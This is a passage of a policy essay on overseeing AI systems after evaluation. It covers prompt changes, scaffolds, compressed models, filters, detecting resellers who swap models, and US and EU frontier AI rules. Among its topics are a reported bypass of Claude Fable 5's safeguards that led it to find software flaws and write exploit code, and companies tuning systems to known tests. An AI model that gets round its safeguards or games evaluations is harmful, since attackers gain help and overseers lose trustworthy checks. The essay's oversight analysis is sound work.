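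On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses were making the program look frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default, and many disliked the results. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March it released an update meant to make sessions quicker and cheaper to resume after an hour's break. The software should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model kept working with almost no record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. They fixed it on 10 April.

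On 16 April, alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. When engineers later ran a wider range of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see the effect of each, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

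These were failures of quality, and a 3% drop on one test is small, but they matter for oversight because they were hard to detect. An outside evaluator using the API would have found nothing wrong during those weeks. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the complaints at first either. Each change reached different users at different times, so the combined effect was hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. The company credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples.

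Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the assistant less capable. That is close to the plan for the pharmacy's chatbot, except that Anthropic chooses the tests and the pass mark and can revise both.

### Experiments with prompts and scaffolds

Companies publish accounts like these after something has gone wrong, so the accounts provide little evidence of the effect of a typical change. Experiments can also measure the effects of typical changes.

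In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models a fact about the user, such as that the user was a socialist, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. Each model then described 50 demographic groups, and a separate program scored how negative each description was. The gap for each group was the difference between its most and least negative scores across the different kinds of user. If a model's scores for centrists ranged from 0.2 for one kind of user to 0.7 for another, the gap would be 0.5.

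The average gap was larger for five of the six models when the fact was in the system prompt than when the user stated it. The increase was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini showed practically no difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who help preserve economic inequality. When the user gave the same information, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who borrow ideas from left and right.

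The models also ranked cases competing for scarce resources, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant. Again, a fact generally moved the rankings further from the model's usual order when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception.

The two versions differed in wording as well as position. Only the system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from position alone. This matters less for oversight, since the weights were identical and a deployer could add both sentences without the user seeing them. The models date from 2024, though, and newer ones may react differently.

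*Safety Under Scaffolding*, a 2026 experiment by David Gringras, varied the software around six leading models. Gringras registered most of the design before collecting the data. The experiment tested the models on questions about bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals, and scored 60,112 answers. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine the results. Each scaffold had its own internal prompts.

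Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The average hid opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. So a regulator couldn't test a scaffold on one model and apply the result to another.

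Some of the map-reduce effect is an artifact of the test. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it often dropped the answer options, so the copies of the model responded as if the question were open-ended. This change in format alone could move scores by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical questions, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods.

Scoring can affect a test's result because another model often does it, using its own prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied only the scoring model's prompt, and the share of DeepSeek V3's answers that counted as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six models tested, most of the variation came from simply rewording that prompt. If a company revised its chatbot's prompt and its scoring prompt at the same time, it couldn't tell which revision had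 changed the result.

Large changes in a system's score can also have mundane causes. *Augur* (2026) describes an app for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes. In a test unrelated to safety, one model's accuracy rose from 0% to 73% (eight of just 11 cases) when the researchers replaced a generic prompt with the one the app uses. With the generic prompt, the models tended to name actions that weren't among the five allowed, so the prompt determined whether the answers were in a usable form.

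### Compressed models

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) warns that people often use a more compressed model than the one the developer tested. It describes tests in eight languages on six models whose weights anyone can download. The compressed versions still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer in multiple-choice tests, but roughly a quarter of their open-ended answers contained a stereotype.

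That figure came from one of the six, Qwen3.6-27B, and stayed between 24% and 27% at every compression level Ferrara compared. It is good evidence that standard tests miss stereotypes in longer answers but, as he acknowledged, weak evidence that compression causes them.

A revised version of *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compares compressed models with the uncompressed originals, concentrating on the Qwen and Gemma families. In one test, models continued an article that began with a stereotype, and a scoring model counted it as a rebuttal if they corrected the stereotype or declined to go on. The rebuttal rate stayed close to the original's down to 4 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 percentage points at 2.8 bits and below.

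Only some of the models that stopped rebutting stereotypes started endorsing them. When the two most compressed versions of Qwen failed to rebut a stereotype that the original would have rebutted, they mostly repeated the opening of the article. Gemma at 2.2 bits endorsed the stereotype in 45% of its answers, up from 28%, but the rise was 5 points instead of 17 when a second model scored the answers. For a 1-bit model derived from Qwen, the rate rose from about 8% to 28%, and the rise was large under both scoring models. But its maker had trained it at 1-bit precision, so its behaviour reflects new training as well as compression.

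Standard checks were poor at detecting these changes. For Gemma and the 1-bit model, scores on the checks moved by only 3 to 8 points, and in behaviours other than the ones that had changed. Qwen at 2.8 bits passed every check but repeated the prompt in a quarter of its article continuations.

A moderately compressed model may behave much like the original, at least on this test, but a heavily compressed one needs testing again. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4 bits, so where the damage begins is unknown. Product names are an unreliable guide to the level of compression, since one version labelled 2-bit used an average of 2.8 bits per weight.

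### Behaviour that prompts barely move

Some behaviour changes little because training has fixed it firmly. Qwen still refused at least 98% of directly harmful requests when compressed to 2.8 bits per weight. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of question set. A test of the weights may remain informative about such behaviour after many changes to the system around them, provided somebody has checked that the behaviour is stable.

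Training can also make bad behaviour hard to remove. In July 2025 Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected xAI's next foundation model to do much better. xAI blamed three lines of instructions, which seems to conflict with Musk's account. Both could be partly right if the lines triggered behaviour that the model had learned from its training data. Deleting the lines would then stop the immediate problem, but a different prompt might trigger it again.

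Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers for *Prompt Governance?* and found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions achieve. Some papers report that explicit safety rules reduce unsafe answers. Others report that giving a model a persona has little effect or an almost random one, that models lose track of instructions in long conversations, and that they sometimes follow a lower-priority instruction more reliably than a higher-priority one. Several found that models follow values from their training more reliably than values a user specifies. The review sorts claims by type and doesn't combine their effect sizes, so it doesn't show which result is typical.

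Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, argue that a prompt shows what a developer intends but does not establish what the model will do. They worry that a regulator could certify a well-written prompt that the model fails to follow, or that a company could write a prompt to please the regulator and use fine-tuning to get different behaviour.

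The same uncertainty applies to repairs. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot suggests more than the labelled dose in 2% of test conversations, and the company adds a sentence in capital letters to its instructions forbidding this. The rate might fall to 0.2%, or it might stay at 2%. It might also fall in short conversations but rise again after twenty messages, when the sentence is far back in the text. The company would have to rerun the tests, including some long conversations, to find out.

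## Can a regulator see and trace what sits on top of the model?

To check a repair like the pharmacy's, a regulator would need to know what the new instruction says, when it went live and which customers it reached. Developers publish some of this. Outsiders can work out a little more by testing the chatbot, but the rest is in company records.

### What developers publish

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic dates each version and keeps old ones online, so anyone can compare them. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for two models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt has a long section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics. This section appeared within days of the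 news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic for training on lyrics, and Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence. The newer prompt also lacks some earlier rules against encouraging users to depend on Claude, such as one against inviting them to keep talking.

Incomplete text can mislead, though. The Fable 5 prompt told Claude to give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation. The Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention ending conversations, but Anthropic may have moved the rule rather than deleted it. When Willison asked Claude about it, Claude described a longer procedure and said the rules came from separate blocks of text that Anthropic adds for particular tools and features. Anthropic doesn't publish those blocks. A model's account of its own instructions isn't proof, but if this one is right, the rule is now somewhere outsiders can't read it.

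Anthropic's prompt pages also leave out Claude Code, so nobody could have used them to find the line about shorter answers that lowered Claude Code's test scores in April 2026.

xAI keeps its prompts for the Grok assistant and the Grok account on X in a public repository. In November 2025 this also included the text that xAI placed ahead of API customers' own prompts. But Willison noticed in July 2025 that a sentence xAI had blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically. With manual updates, a reader sees what an employee posted, which may differ from what Grok was using.

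OpenAI publishes less. The Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the main chatbots of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. OpenAI does publish the instructions for Codex, its programming assistant, and Willison quoted the GPT-5.5 version in April 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. These documents cover far more situations than a system prompt and explain which instructions should take priority when they conflict. But they describe a goal for training, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully match the Model Spec. Neither document lists the instructions, filters and settings that a particular user gets on a particular day.

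### What federal buyers ask for

The US government has started asking for some of this information as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry out the order.

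An agency must ask a vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way to report outputs that break the two principles. If it needs more, it may ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. When the vendor did not develop the model, the agency may ask what prompts, filters or fine-tuning the vendor has added.

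Vought also advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Federal buyers therefore get little access to the model itself, which an approval regime would hold fixed. They may ask about what sits on top of the model, which changes most often, but they don't have to. A footnote says only that agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

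The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles contracts for much of the government, proposed stricter terms in June 2026. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors would have had to give 30 days' notice of a planned material change, such as replacing the model. They would have had to report a change that might increase bias or raise safety concerns within seven days, with more leeway in an emergency. The draft named system prompts as one way to introduce bias. It would also have let the government run unannounced tests without revealing its questions beforehand.

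Contractors objected that they could not meet some of these terms. CGP, a coalition of government suppliers, pointed out in *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) that most of its members use or integrate models that other companies develop, so they can't guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to disclose how it works. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued a clause on 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking. The clause was due to take effect on 19 October, with some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

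### Why approving the text is not enough

If a regulator approved a vendor's prompt telling the model to be truthful and neutral, it would certify the developer's intent and not the system's performance, as Neumann and colleagues warn. The wording is also open to dispute. "Truth-seeking" could mean that a model must cite sources, separate fact from opinion, admit uncertainty or reject a false premise. A rule on neutrality could require a prompt to mention certain topics or to avoid them. People settle such questions using a shared understanding of the words, whereas a model responds to statistical patterns from its training.

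Neumann and colleagues still want companies to keep detailed prompt records. A good record would contain each version of the prompt, the settings in use, the reason for each change and the people who approved that change. An investigator could then find out when an instruction changed and whether the company's practice matched its public promises. Such a record would have been more useful than the prompt alone for investigating the unauthorised edit behind Grok's "white genocide" replies.

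They also want evidence that each instruction works. Companies would test them in different languages and contexts, including with users who try to get around the rules, and repeat the tests after changing the prompt or the system around it. The tests would look for needless refusals as well as unsafe answers. The regulator would then use the prompt as a guide to what it should test.

### Tracing a test result to the running system

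A safety evaluation is useful to a regulator only if the regulator can tell whether the system now answering users is the one the developer tested. That requires something like the chain of custody police keep to show that the item in court is the one they found at the scene.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), looked for this chain in the public documentation of 13 providers. Seven develop models, and six are hosts, which run models for customers. None met the full criterion. The documents did not consistently supply three things:

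- the exact version that the developer evaluated
- an identifier in the API showing which version is answering
- a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or limit the old safety claims.

The researchers also ran four small probes to show why the gap matters, and found that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and time. The first examined answers that steer a user towards something safer without refusing, which a test that only counts refusals could miss. The second compared endpoints, the addresses to which software sends its requests, for the model DeepSeek V3. The third compared languages within a single deployment. The fourth repeated prompts over 30 days, using settings meant to remove randomness from the answers.

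No public record connects the running system to a particular evaluated version, so the researchers could not attribute the differences to a specific mechanism. A difference between two DeepSeek endpoints might come from compression, a filter or a hidden prompt, so it does not show that anyone swapped the model or concealed an update.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give a more detailed picture of nine developers that sell access through their own APIs.

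| What an outsider can find | Developers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of which version each general name refers to | 2 |
| An evaluation naming the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to match an API answer to a published evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

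Most of these developers publish safety results, but outsiders can't connect them to the versions in use. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't specify which dated version produced its figures. DeepSeek used the same name, "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases over 19 months.

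Anthropic is the only developer that names the exact version tested, but not all of its results describe the version that customers use. Some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

Hosts can add another layer, as Microsoft's Azure service does by default when it runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Only one of the seven hosts in the study, Together AI, disclosed how far it had compressed each model. Another, Replicate, labels every deployment with a fingerprint of its contents and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, but both examples show that better labelling is practical.

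One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

### What questions from outside can show

A regulator can also question the system directly instead of relying on the documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls this black-box access, since the auditor sees the questions and answers but not what happens in between. The paper argues that every auditor should have at least this kind of access because it exposes no weights or training data, the same test works on different systems, and auditors can try situations that have not yet arisen. An official could ask the pharmacy's chatbot about a thousand different doses without knowing its prompt.

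But the official can't tell from the answers what the company intended or whether it followed good practice. To learn who removed a safety rule, or whether the company released a prompt after it had failed a test, the official needs internal records. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML 2026 paper, proves that tests of a model's visible answers also can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. The regulator therefore has to test again after a change, and needs to know when one has happened.

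Statistical tests can help a regulator check whether a reseller is supplying the same model as the developer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests the hypothesis that the developer's and reseller's endpoints have the same probability of giving each possible answer, for every request in a chosen set, against the alternative that the probabilities differ for at least one request. Comparing a single pair of answers is not enough, because one model often answers the same question in different ways.

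*AgentProv* (2026) compares models by the tools they choose. Its test offers a model several tools that would do a job equally well, such as three email services, and records which one it picks. In an invented example, the regulator sends the same request 100 times to the developer's endpoint and 100 times to the reseller's. The model picks the three services 70, 20 and 10 times through the developer, and 50, 30 and 20 times through the reseller. The shares differ by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the squares of those differences add up to 0.06.

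To test whether chance could explain the gap, the regulator pools all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and recalculates the gap. Over thousands of repeats, fewer than 1% of the random splits produce a gap of 0.06 or more. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the regulator concludes that the two endpoints behave differently.

Other tests need fewer or shorter answers. Some APIs reveal the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares these probabilities for the first token only, which makes continuous monitoring cheap. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, because a small change in the model is likely to shift those probabilities. These prompts are specific to a model. A prompt with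 this property at one endpoint had 2.4 times higher odds of having it at another endpoint serving the same model, but only 1.07 times higher odds at an endpoint serving a different model.

### What the tests have found

The clearest results come from *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which tested three unofficial resellers on questions about mathematics, science and safety. One reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from the official ones on both the mathematics and science questions. For DeepSeek's chat model, the test found a difference in nearly every combination of reseller and question set.

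A difference in answers doesn't prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test on 36 endpoints, each offering one of two open models. The researchers set ten apart because the host had compressed the weights to about 4 bits, said that it added its own system prompt, or ignored the customer's setting for randomness. Any of these could change the answers even if the host started from the right model. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a test on text alone can detect an inconsistency but can't prove which component changed or whether the change was deliberate.

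With a 5% limit on false alarms, a regulator who tested the 26 remaining endpoints would also expect to wrongly flag one or two in each round, even if none had changed the model. A stricter limit would reduce the false alarms, but the test would miss more real changes.

A reseller could also divert only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverted one in ten, the 20-point gap in the email example would shrink to two points. The regulator would then need about 10,000 requests at each endpoint, instead of 100, to detect the diversion equally well.

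These tests also need a trustworthy reference. If anyone can download the weights, the regulator can run its own copy. For a closed model, the only reference is usually the developer's endpoint. A test can then show that a reseller's system differs from OpenAI's, but not that OpenAI is running the system it evaluated. The regulator could compare OpenAI's endpoint with answers it had recorded earlier, which would reveal a change since then but not whether the first version was the one OpenAI had evaluated.

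Contracts can prevent the test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competitors' use in ways that could cover benchmarking. They propose legal protection for people who test in good faith for research or oversight.

### Secrets, security and too many changes

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) observe in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies commonly justify limits on outside access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. The strength of these reasons depends on the component. Anthropic and xAI publish many of their prompts and still compete, so a general ban on disclosing prompts would be hard to defend. But a business's prompt might contain unpublished prices or supplier details, and the exact threshold of a filter for weapons questions would be more useful to an attacker than to an ordinary customer.

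Volume may be the harder problem. A company that edits each of its 20 prompts every two weeks makes 520 changes a year, not counting changes to filters and routing. That is far more than the NAIC's reviewers handle for any one state. Counting edits wouldn't identify the important ones either. Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its newer models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. That could count as one edit, the same as correcting a spelling mistake.

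Abraham and Bucknall suggest sorting changes by their effects, somewhat as bank supervisors do. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, and a smaller but measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Companies would log any change to a prompt, filter, tool or routing rule within a fixed time. Abraham and Bucknall leave the exact thresholds open, and admit that companies might tune their systems to known tests. Secret or rotating questions would make that harder.

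Confidential filing would address much of the concern about secrecy. Texas already handles some insurers' underwriting guidelines this way, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in their model reports. But officials would be the only outsiders able to read the filings. A filed prompt also goes out of date as soon as the company edits it, so filing works best with a log.

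The log should keep the full text of every version. *Silent Revision* (2026) studied changes to AI developers' published safety frameworks and found that readers could not identify two-thirds of the material changes from the developers' own accounts. The changes they missed were more often ones that loosened the rules. Readers could find the missing changes only by comparing the old and new texts line by line. Willison's collection of Claude prompts shows how little work this can take. His software checks for new versions every day, and an AI model summarises the differences.

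A company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each confidential prompt on the day it goes live. If the company added random characters to the prompt before calculating the fingerprint, nobody could check guesses against it, and the text would stay secret. An inspector who later obtained the prompt and those characters could confirm that nobody had rewritten the prompt. An outside test might expose a prompt that the company never logged, which the fingerprint wouldn't do. If the chatbot's answers shifted on 12 May and the log had no entry for that week, an inspector would know which records to demand, much as an insurance examiner asks for particular files.

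Inspection on demand takes fewer resources than reading every change, but it works only if the company keeps its records and the regulator has the power to see them. Officials should also inspect records from some randomly chosen periods. A rule that applies only when a customer mentions one rare drug might never affect the answers to test questions, and an inspector would then find it only by reading the prompt.

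## What frontier AI laws and bills attach to

An inspector can demand a developer's records only if a law allows it. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed several bills. In June 2026 the US government also used export controls against a newly released model, and its developer took it offline for almost three weeks. These regimes differ in what gets reviewed, who reviews it and which changes require another review. It is often unclear whether a new prompt or a weaker safeguard would require one.

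### A relaxed filter on unchanged weights

To compare the regimes, suppose a developer sells access to a frontier model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Companies use it to repair their own programs, but an attacker could use it to break into someone else's. A filter therefore scores each request for danger and blocks those above a threshold.

The service gets 100,000 requests a day about software security, and 1,000 of them come from attackers. At first the filter blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and lets 10 through. It also blocks 10% of the 99,000 harmless requests, or 9,900. Customers complain, so the company raises the threshold. The filter now blocks only 2% of the harmless requests, or 1,980, but it lets through 5% of the attackers' requests, or 50.

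The weights have the same fingerprint as before, and an evaluator who tested the model with the filter off would get the same result on both days. But attackers now get five times as many answers. The change may still be sensible, because the model also answers 7,920 more legitimate requests a day, some from people fixing the flaws that attackers look for. To find out whether it is, somebody would have to check how much the 40 extra answers help an attacker.

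*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a similar change that Anthropic made to its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model with a very broad filter on biology questions, because perfecting the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After the release, it rewrote the rules that define what the filter blocks to allow more harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the filter and checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests. Relaxing a filter can be a careful process, but here the company ran that process itself.

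### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. None of them requires a developer to get state approval before releasing a model.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing that risk. A developer must also publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The state's attorney general can seek penalties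 of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but the law doesn't define a substantial modification. The company with the relaxed filter therefore sets its own criteria for when a new report is needed. If those criteria cover only new training and new abilities, it can raise the filter's threshold without reporting anything.

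The framework might still cover the filter if the company promises in it that the filter will block 99% of attackers' requests. The company must then keep that promise or change the framework, and it must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. A promise of only "appropriate safeguards" gives the attorney general much less to enforce, so the law gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the promises vague.

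New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The state has put its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already requires car insurers to file the rules that sort drivers into price tiers. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to file their filter settings, which goes well beyond publishing a framework.

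Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who read the company's change records could find the relaxed filter, but perhaps not until a year after the change. An audit of whether the company followed its framework would also share the weakness of California's law, because a vague framework is easy to follow.

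How officials apply these laws may matter as much as the wording. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. For example, if California treated weakening a safeguard as a substantial modification, developers would probably find it simpler to apply that reading everywhere.

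### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

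Under the code, a developer gives the AI Office a report on each model, including an argument that its risks are acceptable. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. The developer must update the report if something materially undermines that argument. The code's examples of such changes include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer and a material change in how people use the model. If the developer causes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market.

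This comes closer than the state laws to covering the relaxed filter. If the company told the AI Office that the risk was acceptable because the filter stopped 99% of attackers' requests, it would have to redo its assessment before relaxing the filter to stop only 95%. But if it had shown that the model was safe enough without any filter, it could change the threshold freely. The amount of review depends on how much the company's safety argument relies on the filter, which seems right.

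But the company makes the first judgment about whether the change undermines its argument. The rules also have a gap for other businesses that use the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Turning down a filter uses almost no computing power, so a business that does this on a model it hosts would generally not become the provider.

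### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon found that certain prompts got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify flaws in software. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as a first for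 US export controls.

In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that result, but others with access to the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. If the result holds up, the government acted because a safeguard had failed, even though the failure gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

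Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming than the old filter did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

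In its account, Anthropic describes new safeguards and doesn't mention retraining Fable, although it doesn't explicitly say that the weights stayed the same. If they did, the government based its decision on the controls around the model. Its 26 June approval of Mythos's return to a set of US organisations also suggests this, because Mythos has the same underlying model as Fable and fewer safeguards. Officials were apparently willing to accept the model with either a stronger filter or a restricted list of users.

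Besides the filter, Anthropic had to agree to a set of security commitments before the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with the tests. It also promised to tell officials about significant ways around its safeguards and share whatever it built in response. The settlement therefore covers the company's future conduct as well as one model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls it a fragile truce.

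Neither promise clearly covers a company that relaxes an existing filter months after release because customers find it annoying. The promise of early access applies before a release, and the promise to share safeguards applies to new ones built after a bypass or a pattern of misuse.

Anthropic changed other safeguards besides the cyber filter after releasing Fable. The model launched with hidden limits on its help with developing frontier language models. Users objected, and within days Anthropic decided to make the limits visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic later changed the biology filter too, making at least three changes to the model's safeguards. The government's order prompted only the change that made the system stricter.

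### Voluntary testing and informal licensing

Ten days before the order against Fable, President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call (2026) described the reviews as voluntary, and Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the executive order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Any developer that watched the Fable episode would still have good reason to get officials' agreement before releasing its next model, and that agreement could become a licence in practice even if no statute requires one.

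Informal control has some advantages. The government acted three days after Fable's release, when there was no federal law on frontier AI. Officials also didn't have to decide whether a filter was part of the model, because they could ask about anything that worried them.

The disadvantage is that nobody knows the standard. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the use of "potentially legally questionable" powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to replace them soon. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said at the time of the order that it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. Without that, a company has to guess what would satisfy the government, and its competitors have to guess whether the same rule applies to them. Maryland's insurance files let reporters check the state's decision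 on Allstate six years later, but nobody can check the Fable decision that way unless the Commerce Department publishes its reasons.

The lack of a standard matters more because Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses. If one bypass were enough to withdraw a model, the government could withdraw any of them. Anthropic is therefore drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

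- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it.

The same scale could help sort changes to a filter. A looser filter would score high on the last two criteria, since an attacker only has to ask. Its scores on the first two would depend on what the 40 extra answers contained. But the companies drafting the scale would also be scoring failures in their own products, so an outsider should check the scores.

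Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Hiring an auditor is not enough, because the auditor would also need to see the history of a company's filters and prompts.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of modification

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a long draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In July they followed it with a narrower bill on catastrophic risk, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill identifies models by computing power and companies by their spending and revenue. It defines a large developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. A very large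 developer is one that has spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion.

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they had followed it. Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The second check is important because a company can faithfully follow a weak framework.

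Under the July text, two kinds of change would require a developer to publish a document, but neither would require permission. A material modification is a significant change to the developer's framework, including to how the developer assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk under it. The developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days after the change. A substantial modification is a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish a report on the model before or when it makes that change.

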